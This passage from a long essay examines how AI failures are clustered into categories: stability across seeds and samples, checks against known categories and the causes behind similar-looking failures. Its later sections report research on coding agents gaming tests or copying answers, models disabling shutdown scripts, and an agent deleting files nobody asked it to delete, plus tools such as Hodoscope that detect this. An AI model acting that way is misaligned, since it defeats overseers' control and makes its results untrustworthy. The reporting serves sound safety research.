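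But a careful developer might never see it, because the usual advice is to run k-means from several starting points and keep the best result. With ten starts, the chance that all of them lead to the division by cause is about 1 in 59,000. Mourer and colleagues seldom saw jumping once they had chosen good starting points, even with too many clusters. The remaining instability came from jittering, a slight movement of the boundaries between clusters. Jittering moves many failures to a different cluster only when a boundary runs through a crowded region.

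Both effects support von Luxburg's conclusion that stability mainly detects when the number of clusters is too high. Asking for too many clusters forces the algorithm to split a real group, which tends to make the result unstable. The right number tends to give a stable result, but the result with too few can be stable or unstable. The conclusion holds best for about ten roughly round clusters, rather than a hundred, and the proofs for the k-means algorithm used in practice cover only very simple data. Whether similar results hold for methods as different as HDBSCAN is an open question.

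Mourer and colleagues cluster the members of each group again to check whether there are too few clusters. They accept a division only if it is stable and its groups have no stable divisions of their own. In the toy data at w = 0.7, the medical group divides stably by cause, so a division that keeps "medical failures" as one group would fail this test, while the division into four kinds would pass.

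With k-means, the method's best version found the right number of clusters in 56 of 73 artificial data sets, compared with 46 for the silhouette score and 45 and 20 for two older stability methods. It also correctly returned a single cluster for five data sets that had no clusters. Only seven of the data sets in the study were real, and the researchers had to transform most of those before the known classes formed clusters. The method therefore has a good record on data with clean groups, but embedded failures may not form such groups.

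### New seeds and new samples

A clustering's stability is always relative to a particular change. Changing the random seed tests whether the clusters depend on chance choices in the algorithm, and drawing a new sample tests whether they depend on which failures were collected. Using a new summariser or embedding model changes the features, as Michener did when he switched from larval to adult bees. Developers can also shuffle the data, test other models or repeat the work some months later.

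Changing the seed is the easiest of these checks. *One note in three* clustered 618 errors in AI-written medical notes with three UMAP seeds and obtained 17, 20 and 21 clusters. The adjusted Rand index between pairs of runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.73. Other clustering settings gave 17 to 54 clusters. The paper concludes that the count is stable "only to within a few", which is a fair description of the variation across seeds but understates the variation across settings.

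*TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a rival method for grouping texts, reports an index of about 0.72 between runs of standard tools and argues that variation of this size undermines trust in them. Both figures are lower than the 0.88 for the overconfidence scale, which has no clusters. The comparison is imperfect because 17 clusters have many more boundaries than two clusters do, but it shows why the index needs a baseline from null data.

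The index also depends on whether analysts include the items that HDBSCAN leaves out as noise. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), which studies descriptions of AI agents in a decentralised registry, compares the original clustering with runs on four other seeds. The index averages 0.97 among descriptions that both runs put in a cluster. It falls to 0.71 when unclustered descriptions are included, mostly because descriptions move in and out of the noise between runs. A study that leaves half of its failures unclustered should therefore report both figures.

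*ibUMAP* (2026) presents a more repeatable version of UMAP but warns that HDBSCAN can return different clusters even when the overall layout remains similar. Fixing the seed would make the clusters identical every time, but it would only hide this variation.

Testing stability on new samples takes more care, because failures often come in batches. All 11 errors in one cluster of *One note in three* come from a single consultation. The clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but several of the notes recorded the splint as applied. If the team resampled the 618 errors individually, nearly every sample would contain some of those 11, and the cluster could look stable. If they instead drew 142 consultations at random with replacement, this consultation and its cluster would be missing from about 37% of the samples.

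Another cluster of 18 errors comes from one consultation, and one of 21 errors comes from two. The team treats these clusters as examples of what can go wrong and reports rates only for the seven clusters that draw on at least ten consultations each. This is a sensible rule for any collection in which one conversation or test question can produce many failures.

### Shuffling the data

Some developers skip the embedding and have a language model read the items one at a time, giving each an existing label or inventing a new one. The order matters because early items determine which labels are available for later ones. Soroka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on samples of 250 conversations and found that the groups changed when they shuffled the data. On a set of shopping conversations, the model put everything under "Online Shopping and Purchase". A single group is perfectly stable but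 useless, and Levine and Domany warn analysts to ignore such trivial solutions.

To reduce the dependence on order, Soroka and colleagues developed LLM-guided clustering. A language model first summarises each user's goal, and k-means divides the embedded summaries into more groups than the team expects to need. The language model then describes each group after reading ten summaries from inside it and ten from outside. It decides whether to merge pairs of groups, starting with the two whose descriptions are most similar, and the process ends when it has rejected every remaining merger. The language model makes no other clustering decisions, although its summaries also affect the groups.

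The new method gave very similar groups on repeated runs for three of the five collections. It was less stable on insurance conversations, which could be grouped by task or type of business, and on programming conversations, which could be grouped by type of question or programming language. These collections resemble the toy data at w = 0.5, which can reasonably be divided in two ways. The team notes that a developer can change the summary prompt to focus on a particular attribute. That would probably make the groups more stable, but the developer would have chosen between the two divisions in advance.

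Other results suggest that language models group less consistently than algorithms. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compares two ways of building software engineering taxonomies over five runs each. The method that clusters embeddings generally varied less than the one that relies more on a language model. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a language model grouped the same pieces of feedback five times, and the adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.41 on another.

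Researchers disagree on what counts as a good stability score. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a language model re-sorted 200 cities into categories after each of five shuffles. The index against the original categories ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, which the paper calls robust, whereas *TriTopic* treats 0.72 as a serious problem. All of these scores are well above chance, but none is high enough for a developer to rely on the group assigned to any particular item.

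The same categories can recur across runs even if the items assigned to each category change. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a method in which a language model lists features that distinguish how two models reason. Five runs with different seeds produced 93 features, and most groups of similar features included examples from at least four runs. This is good evidence that the same themes recur, but it does not show that a given piece of reasoning would be described the same way each time. All five runs also used the same language model to write the features, so a tendency of that model could recur in every run.

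### Changing the judge, the models or the date

Instructions to a language-model judge can have a larger effect than the choice of random seed. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) examined 1,546 wrong answers to mathematics problems from twelve models. A judge looked for evidence of several predefined kinds of failure, including "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it, and "Reasoning Drift", in which a later step goes wrong after a correct start. Half of the answers showed evidence of more than one kind, so a program gave each answer the first label that fitted.

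Collapse was the most common label for every model when the program checked for it first. When Beesetty made the program check for drift first, drift became the most common label for eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, collapse accounted for between 26% and 76% of the failures. Repeating the labelling in the original order would have given the same result every time, so it would not have revealed that the results depended on the order.

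Beesetty also asked native speakers of the test's eleven languages to judge a sample of the answers. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly about which answers were wrong (a kappa of 0.93) but hardly at all about which showed collapse (0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed fairly well with the first group on the clear cases (0.66). When Beesetty gave the judge the same instructions as the humans, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the wording of the instructions rather than from the model.

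A judge's standard also determines which failures enter the collection. *One note in three* reports that the same model confirmed 9% of 1,295 possible errors under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one. Clusters that are stable across samples of the strictly confirmed errors might look quite different in the larger collection confirmed under the lenient instruction.

Comparing models is also complicated because models that fail more often supply more data. Huang and colleagues found that the number of failure clusters rises with a model's error rate (a correlation of 0.86), and they take this number as a sign of how varied the model's failures are. But HDBSCAN can form more clusters of a given minimum size when there are more failures to cluster. Drawing the same number of failures from each model before clustering would show how much of the correlation remains.

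If three random seeds give between 17 and 21 clusters for the same failures, a rise from 17 clusters in January to 20 in February is no evidence that the model has developed new ways of failing. A developer could make cluster sizes comparable by assigning February's failures to January's clusters. But that would force any new kind of failure into an old cluster, so it would help to also record how many failures lie far from every existing cluster.

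### Recurrence and intervention in TRUE

In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) repeated a whole pipeline, not just the clustering step. In this pipeline, a language model sorts test problems into classes such as algebra or logical reasoning. It compares a model's wrong solutions with correct ones, describes where they diverge and merges similar descriptions into a short list of failure modes. Yang ran the pipeline three times on subsamples of 5, 10, 20 and 40 problems from each of six classes. The average Jaccard score between the resulting lists was never below 0.59 and once reached 1.

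Yang concludes that the method identifies failure modes reliably even from 10 or 20 problems. But each list contains only five modes. Two lists score 4/6 ≈ 0.67 if they share four modes and 3/7 ≈ 0.43 if they share three, so an average of 0.59 suggests that one or two of the five modes usually changed. If the language model had only seven plausible modes to choose from, picking five at random would give an average of 0.57. Larger subsamples did not consistently raise the score. For algebra, it was 0.59 with 5 problems and with 40.

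The order of importance was less stable. Yang compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Average τ ranged from 0.00 to 0.71, and with 40 problems it was never above 0.44. A developer could not rely on such a ranking to decide what to repair first.

Yang also tested the failure modes by intervention, which can provide evidence about causes that repetition cannot. The method adds a failure mode to problems that the model had solved, removes or simplifies it in problems that the model had failed, and checks whether the answers change. It does this for different combinations of modes and calculates a Shapley value for each mode i:

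φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here K is the number of modes, S is a set of modes that does not include i, and v(S) is how often the model answers correctly when the modes in S are present. The sum runs over every such set, so the value is the average effect of adding mode i to the others. It was largest in magnitude for calculating areas in elementary algebra problems (0.37) and for applying formulas in algebra (0.32).

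These tests show that certain features of a problem affect whether the model solves it. They are weaker evidence of a specific defect, because adding an area calculation may make a problem harder for any solver, just as simplifying a problem often makes it easier. Comparing each change with an unrelated change that affects difficulty by a similar amount would distinguish a specific defect from general difficulty.

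### What stability means for a failure category

Stability directly supports only one of the six premises behind a list of harms, the premise that the groups recur. Instability therefore counts against a category. If a cluster disappears when the clustering runs with a new random seed, an engineer can't plan a repair around it.

However, an unstable cluster may still correspond to something real. In the toy data at w = 0.5, the division by cause appears in only half of the samples, even though deference causes failures throughout. In that case, the developer should stop presenting either division as the natural one and look for other evidence of deference, such as the effect of removing users' false claims from the prompts.

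A cluster can be stable without being a meaningful harm category. In the earlier example, the summariser gives a quarter of the toy failures the wrong cause. Clustering those summaries with new seeds would keep returning the same two groups, because the mistakes are already in the text being clustered. A group that reappears under several kinds of change is less likely to be an artefact of any one choice. But a "medical failures" group could reappear every time and still mix deference with invented sources.

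## Whether clusters match known categories and help in use

Silhouette scores and stability tests use only the data that produced the clusters. An external check compares the clusters with information the algorithm did not use. A developer can check whether the clusters agree with categories that people already trust, such as engineers' records of which defect caused each failure, or whether someone does a particular job better with the clusters than without them.

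Suppose someone has recorded the true topic and cause of each of the 800 toy failures, and a manager sends each cluster to the team that suits most of the failures in it.

| Check | Clusters by topic | Clusters by cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the record of topics (adjusted Rand index) | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement with the record of causes (adjusted Rand index) | 0 | 1 |
| Failures that reach the right subject expert | 100% | 50% |
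| Failures that reach the right repair team | 50% | 100% |

Each division passes two of the checks perfectly and does no better than random groups on the other two. A claim that clusters match expert categories or are useful therefore means little unless the developer says which categories or what job.

### Validity for a purpose

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing what it will be used for. In an earlier version of the paper, Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009) give the example of a music service that groups songs to shrink its data before recommending any. If the recommendations improve, it does not matter whether the groups mean anything, or even whether they change completely with each new sample. People who explore data in search of ideas have stricter needs, because they would waste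 limited time on groups that reflect noise.

The same paper argues that no neutral measure of clustering quality could have settled the dispute between phenetics and cladistics, because these two schools of biological classification wanted answers to different questions.

In *What are the true clusters?*, Christian Hennig (2015) distinguishes constructive from realist aims in clustering. Researchers with a constructive aim divide the data because the division is convenient, as a company might divide its customers for advertising. Researchers with a realist aim want to find a structure that already exists, such as species, but they still have to decide which structure counts and how it shows in the data. Biologists often define a species by which organisms interbreed, but they usually have only genetic or bodily measurements and need further knowledge to connect the two. Developers who look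 for causes of failure in embedded summaries likewise need further knowledge to connect the summaries to the causes.

One objection is that this view leaves "meaningful" undefined. Suppose a manager wants to share 800 failures equally among eight reviewers. Eight random groups of 100 would serve that purpose, but nobody would call them types of failure. If every clustering is good for some purpose, then being valid for a purpose isn't enough to justify treating clusters as a taxonomy.

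Hennig thinks that people construct categories, but that a reality outside their control limits which categories work. He asks researchers to say openly what would make a cluster "true" in their study, which gives the word a meaning within that study but not across studies. He later applied this idea by scoring a clustering on several separate qualities, which users weight according to their needs. He puts the scores on a common scale by comparing them with those of deliberately crude random clusterings of the same data.

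The purpose also determines how much a user needs to know about causes. Guyon and colleagues imagine patients with the same symptoms, whose disease might come from an inherited mutation, a poor diet or contagion. Groups that ignore the cause may be good enough for summarising the records or predicting who is ill. But a doctor who wants to prevent new cases needs to know the cause, because a change of diet cures scurvy but does not stop an infection. The objection is therefore strongest against people who call their clusters "useful" without naming a use. If the use is specific and demanding, clusters can need almost all the properties that "meaningful" was supposed to convey.

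### Clio and the recovery of known topics

Anthropic built *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as its topic. The system embeds the answers and groups them with k-means, often into thousands of clusters. A language model then names each cluster from a sample of its members and helps arrange the clusters in a hierarchy.

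To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages. They divided broad categories into narrower ones and produced conversations for each. Clio then formed its own narrow clusters from the conversations and matched them to the broad categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

This is good evidence that the summaries, embeddings and names preserve a conversation's topic, but much weaker evidence that Clio could find an unknown type of failure. The artificial conversations came from separate categories by design, whereas Tamkin and colleagues describe real conversations as "fundamentally a continuous manifold" without well-separated clusters. Identifying a topic from a text is also easy, while identifying the cause of a failure may not be.

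Hennig argues that, in general, recovering known classes is informative only if those classes resemble the ones a researcher hopes to find. He adds that researchers hardly ever discuss this resemblance.

The evidence that Clio is useful is stronger. It revealed a large cluster of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. The cluster prompted the investigation, but staff based the removal on what they found.

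The team also used clusters to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. For each cluster, they compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how concerning a language model judged them to be. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but there were exceptions. For example, the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Developers can act on these findings even if the clusters aren't natural categories.

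These cases show that some clusters led to useful discoveries, but not how many led to none or how much abuse Clio missed. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

### What outside researchers could check

Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received the resulting categories and their sizes.

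The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by comparing Claude's answers with the text, but they could not do this with the Claude conversations, which Anthropic kept private. WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster description before release and removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had caused the system to make errors. The researchers could not check the remaining results for similar errors.

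METR found a partial way around this. Its study relied on Claude's guesses of how long programming tasks would take without AI, so METR compared such guesses with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This check was possible because a task's duration can be measured. It is harder to find an independent record of whether a reply was sycophantic.

In the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that Clio's published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics. The original study did not validate judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, so the 94% figure does not support a cluster called "overconfidence". Anthropic also says the naming prompt is slightly biased towards clusters that clearly describe harm, so ordinary agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

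The wording of a question can also create failures. If researchers ask for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one even where it behaved well, and the clusters will be mostly trivial complaints. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It also recommends using a fixed set of categories to measure how common a problem is, and open-ended clusters only to see what each category contains.

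### Eight kinds of robot failure

Comparing clusters with expert categories for the same failures tests agreement more directly. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) used 100 simulated videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts had already defined eight failure modes. One AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated a likely cause for each failure from frames of the video. Another, o4-mini, sorted these explanations into clusters several times, using differently worded prompts, and merged the results into one list.

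To compare the L discovered clusters with the N = 8 expert modes, a language model gave every pair a similarity Sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The team then calculated two scores:

Cluster precision = (1/L) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ

Taxonomy coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ

Precision averages each discovered cluster's best match score among the expert modes. Coverage instead uses each expert mode's best match among the clusters. The team compared its method with BERTopic, a common tool that clusters embeddings and lists each cluster's typical words, and with a version in which a language model named BERTopic's clusters.

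| Method | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 |
| BERTopic with names from a language model | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Gupta and colleagues, average of single runs | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Gupta and colleagues, merged list | 0.920 | 1.000 |

The merged list did best, but the scoring is lenient. BERTopic, with a language model naming the clusters, produced only four, including "Robot planning failures", "Robot task failures" and "Flawed robot plans". Gupta and colleagues rightly criticise these as broad and overlapping. The four clusters still scored 0.875 for coverage of eight expert-defined failure modes, so a list can score highly even if its categories are not clearly distinct.

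The formulas help explain this. Suppose the expert modes are deference and invented sources, and the clusters are "agrees with the user", "accepts false claims" and "gives wrong answers". If their similarities to the two modes are (1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), precision is 0.8 and coverage is 0.75. The duplicate, "accepts false claims", is barely penalized, and the vague third cluster counts as half a discovery of invented sources.

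The formulas also compare only descriptions, not which failures are in each cluster. Gupta and colleagues tested the explanations separately, and a language model judged that 76% of those for the simulated videos agreed with the experts' reasons. Coverage can therefore be perfect even when the explanations of many individual failures are wrong. In another test, the team assigned explanations to the discovered modes with an F1 score of about 0.86, compared with 0.32 when they matched embeddings.

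Another weakness is that the team used o4-mini both to build the taxonomy and as the judge in evaluations that relied on a language model, so the scores may be biased towards o4-mini's own way of describing failures. A different judge might have scored the matches differently. In Beesetty's study, two other models' labels for the type of failure agreed only weakly with the judge's.

The same method produced categories of car crashes that resemble an official American list, and Gupta and colleagues stress that the method had no predefined labels. But a language model may have learned such lists from its training data, so it could reproduce familiar categories even if the videos provided little support for them.

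The study tests usefulness without requiring the clusters to match an expert list. For a robot that navigates offices, the discovered failure modes included collisions with featureless walls and thin protruding objects. Extra training data collected near such features cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same amount of data from across the building lowered it only to 34%.

This is a substantial practical gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the categories. Collecting data wherever the robot had crashed, without sorting the crashes, might have worked as well. In a better-controlled experiment, the team asked a model to warn of collisions, both with and without the list of failure modes in its prompt. The list raised the F1 score from 54% to 71% on driving videos and from 70% to 78% on videos from a different collection. Here the categories themselves seem to have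 helped, although a list written by experts might have helped just as much.

### Teaching people where a model fails

A list of failure patterns could also help users decide when to trust a model. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues clustered questions to find where a language model was likely to fail, then taught users the patterns. The users did not become more accurate at answering questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

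They began by checking whether there were any patterns to teach. For a group of questions G, they calculated

coverage = wrong answers in G / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in G / right answers in G

Coverage here is the share of a model's errors that fall in one group, unlike the taxonomy coverage in the robot study. The team counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least a third of the questions wrong. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by skill, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

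The patterns were therefore real in that some kinds of question had high error rates, but the evidence does not show that the errors within a group had one cause. On the mathematics questions of MMLU, a general exam benchmark, every subject exceeded the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, so users would learn little more than not to trust the model with mathematics.

The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the known groups. A language model rated the best match for each group from 1 to 5, and its ratings were close to a human's for the one method they checked. The researchers considered a 4 accurate enough for teaching, while descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored between 2.2 and 4.5, depending on the test. Mozannar's method of clustering embeddings never scored above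 3.3, but a second embedding method ranged from 1.7 to 4.5.

A method that contrasted wrong answers with correct ones did worse than the simple prompt in six of seven tests. This is some evidence against the suggestion, drawn from cladistics, that correct answers should help to identify what is distinctive about failures. But the known groups were school subjects and skills, so the tests rewarded descriptions of topic. Adding the tested model's reasoning sometimes lowered the score because the descriptions then focused on how complex a problem was or how many steps it took. Such a description may be too vague to teach, but it may also be closer to the cause of the failure than "linear equations" is, and it would get a lower score in either case. The tests also did not penalise false patterns, since they scored only the best match for each known pattern.

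Finally, 20 people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, studied Mozannar's automatically generated patterns, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the AI's failures. The average improvement was large relative to the spread between people (a Cohen's d of 0.88). Stringham and colleagues argue that how well people anticipate failures is a fairer measure than the combined accuracy of the user and the AI, because someone may know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it.

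The result is encouraging but preliminary, because the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, and no comparison group studied made-up patterns. The benefit also varied by topic. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that didn't match them. Patterns from a method that recovered the known groups poorly still helped most users, so patterns can be useful without closely matching known groups.

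### A few filters for many errors

In narrow domains, a category can be precise enough for a computer to check. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) studied five fairly small models on four tasks: writing code in two programming languages, designing molecules, and summarising conversations without revealing private data. An outside checker, such as a compiler for code, marked the invalid outputs. A larger language model then wrote short programs, called filters, to recognise recurring errors before an output was complete. The team discarded filters that rejected too many valid outputs.

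A few filters often caught a large share of the errors. For one model writing in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, 20 filters caught 74% of the invalid outputs, and the three most active caught 52%. One filter that checked for three non-existent commands caught 35%. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the full set of filters caught 45% to 99% of errors, and the top three caught 17% to 76%. The exception was a model that wrote valid TypeScript 95% of the time, which left only 25 errors to learn from.

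The filters were also useful. In one case, rejecting outputs that triggered a filter and trying again raised the compile rate for TypeScript programs from 16% to 70% on problems the team had not used to learn the filters.

These results support the idea that errors can be concentrated in a few recurring forms, but they provide little evidence about clustering embeddings. Where the checker supplied error codes, the system sorted the errors by those codes before looking for patterns, so it started from categories that the checker's designers had already written. Also, no program can determine whether a reply harmed someone as clearly as a compiler can determine whether code is valid.

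A filter can also be useful without describing a meaningful type of failure. One filter rejected any output that began with blank space. This worked for a small Qwen model because its outputs that began this way were almost always empty, but the filter would reject most of the valid programs from Google's Gemma, which often starts on a new line. Blocking one error can expose others. After the first round of filters for one model, the most common syntax error fell from 260 to 7 of 500 outputs, while another type of error rose from 23 to 51.

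### New categories and mixed causes

Agreement with known categories is a poor test of a new one. If Gupta and colleagues had found a genuine ninth kind of robot failure, it would have resembled none of the eight expert modes and lowered their precision score, just as a meaningless cluster would have. In *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings*, Färber, Günnemann and colleagues (2010) note that clusters which depart from known labels may be what an analyst wants, and that such tests penalise an algorithm for leaving out unusual items when every item has a label. They recommend giving each item several labels, which in the toy data would mean recording both topic and cause. That would stop a test from treating a valid grouping as a mistake, but only for categories that somebody had already thought of.

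Success with known categories can still increase trust in a method, especially if the test resembles the intended use. A developer could train a model to defer more often, mix the resulting failures with ordinary ones on many topics, and check whether the method groups the deference failures together. This would be harder than Clio's test because topic alone would not identify those failures. Success would be fair evidence that the method can group failures that share a cause across different topics, though an unknown cause might have subtler effects on the text.

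Usefulness can validate a new category without an existing list of categories to check it against, but a group of failures with mixed causes may also be useful. Comparing the clusters with a placebo can at least show whether the grouping itself helps. Guyon and colleagues mention "placebo clustering" as a baseline for judging how well clusters help people explore data. The placebo could be plausible but made-up patterns for Stringham's users, and arbitrary groups of tasks for *FailureScope*'s predictions.

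Whether a cluster is useful also depends on the task. Sending the medical failures in the toy example to a doctor for review works whatever their causes, but a fix aimed at deference would leave at least half of them in place, which would show that the cluster mixes failures with different causes.

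## Whether similar-looking failures share a cause

An engineer who plans one fix per cluster assumes that removing a single cause would prevent every failure in it. But people can look for that cause in different places. Suppose a test asks a coding agent to rewrite some missing software, and the agent copies the original from an old version of the files. The person running the test might blame the environment, because the old version should have been out of reach. A researcher who studies the inside of the model might look for the process that led it to search for the answer. A developer might blame the training, because rewarding a model for every passed test also rewards passing by cheating.

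They could all be right, since removing any one of these causes might prevent the copying. Training pressure is the hardest of them to see in a single failure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers compress what they want into a single score, and training then amplifies whatever traits raise that score most easily. Excessive length and deferential formatting can both result from this, although they look quite different.

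### Kinds and their mechanisms

The philosopher Richard Boyd described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps producing them together. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies this account to medicine. A disease's symptoms, response to treatment and likely course go together because of what the disease does inside the body, so a doctor who recognises a few of the symptoms can predict which treatment will help. Similarly, if a group of failures formed a kind in Boyd's sense, they would share a cause, and a developer could repair a few of them and expect the same repair to work on the rest.

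Craver objected in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that Boyd's account does not free classification from human interests. If kinds have to match mechanisms, we should split a cluster that has two mechanisms and merge two clusters that share one. But people partly decide by convention which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. Suppose one agent copies old code and another edits the tests. Benchmark maintainers will see two kinds of failure, because each needs its own repair, while the people who train the models may see one, because the same reward encouraged both.

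Boyd's supporters can reply that several mechanisms often sustain a kind together, so there is no need to pick one. This reply fits failures with several causes, but an engineer still needs to know which cause a repair will remove. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (2021) examines two other attempts to save the account, one of which leaves out causes altogether. That version would be less useful for failures, because a clustering algorithm already groups them without identifying their causes.

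Craver's objection is less of a problem for a developer than for a philosopher who wants a single list of kinds. The developer's interests determine whether they ask about the environment, the model or the training, but whether a particular repair to the environment will stop all the failures in a cluster doesn't depend on those interests.

### One look, several causes

A false answer looks much the same whether or not the model has the correct information. *HACK* (2025) separates the two cases and tests the separation by steering, or adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. Steering should help only if the model has the correct information. It reduced false answers by up to 22% where the model had the information and by less than 8% where it did not. The difference fits the prediction, but most of the errors remained in both cases, so missing knowledge can't be the only reason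 steering fails.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction and predicts that lightweight changes at the time of answering will fix errors where the knowledge is accessible, while other errors will need new information. Those other errors turned out to be the hardest to fix even with outside information. Since the text of a false answer may not show which kind of error it is, clustering the answers is unlikely to separate the two kinds.

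Models that interfere with their own shutdown are another example. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some disabled the shutdown script. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped doing this once the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority. The paper concluded that the model had been misguidedly trying to complete its main task. But Palisade found that OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled the script even when given an extremely clear instruction of this kind. A later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, also found large differences between the thirteen models it tested in more than 100,000 trials.

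A cluster of "shutdown resistance" would therefore contain failures that respond differently to the same change. That is a reason to suspect different causes, although the models might share one tendency that varies in strength. Gemini could likewise have a weak tendency to avoid shutdown that a direct order overrides, in which case the clearer prompt stopped the behaviour without removing its cause.

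Sometimes an analyst has to guess at the cause of an incident to decide whether it belongs in the collection. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real cases of AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent might have had a conflicting goal, or it might have misread or forgotten its instructions. The study instructs its classifier to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it makes the size of any "scheming" cluster depend partly on that rule.

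### Hodoscope's comparison of agents

Comparing failures with one another may not reveal what is unusual about them. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) compare groups of agents instead. They reason that misbehaviour is often distinctive, since a model may exploit a loophole that other models don't, or do something on one test that it does on no other.

Hodoscope, their tool, works on single actions, such as a command that searches a file. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out the names of files and software, so that two agents looking for a definition in different programs get nearly the same summary. The tool embeds the summaries, lays them out on a two-dimensional t-SNE map and estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. For group g and a point p on the map, it then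 calculates

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ f_h(p)

where f_g is the density of group g, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every other group h. A high value marks a place where group g is unusually active. People can click on the points there and read the original actions, or they can follow a ranked list. The ranking favours actions with a high density difference that lie far from actions already on the list, so that a reviewer doesn't read twenty copies of the same thing. The tool itself never labels an action as bad.

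Zhong and colleagues tried it on more than 63,000 actions from three sources. In Commit0, agents rewrite code removed from a software library. In ImpossibleBench, agents get programming tasks they can pass only by gaming the tests. The third source was a run of the SWE-bench programming test in which the model iQuest-Coder could see future fixes in the files' history. The team measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching a confirmed case of misbehaviour, averaged over ten random halves of the data.

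| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density of the target group alone | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method is 6 to 23 times as fast as reading at random. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, using the target group's density alone worked nearly as well. Commit0 was an easy test because 17% of the target model's actions counted as misbehaviour. The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where embedding the raw text was no better than reading at random. This is probably because raw actions group by the software they concern, and topic affects the clustering of failures in the same way. Replacing the models that wrote and embedded the summaries with weaker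 ones from 2024 hardly changed the results.

The HDBSCAN test clustered the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters, rather than simply clustering the failures. Zhong and colleagues also chose the minimum cluster size that gave the best result on each source, an advantage no real user would have. The method still did worse than Hodoscope on every source, and worse than chance on SWE-bench. They suggest that it finds actions unlike those of other models but can't separate one-off oddities from things the target model does repeatedly.

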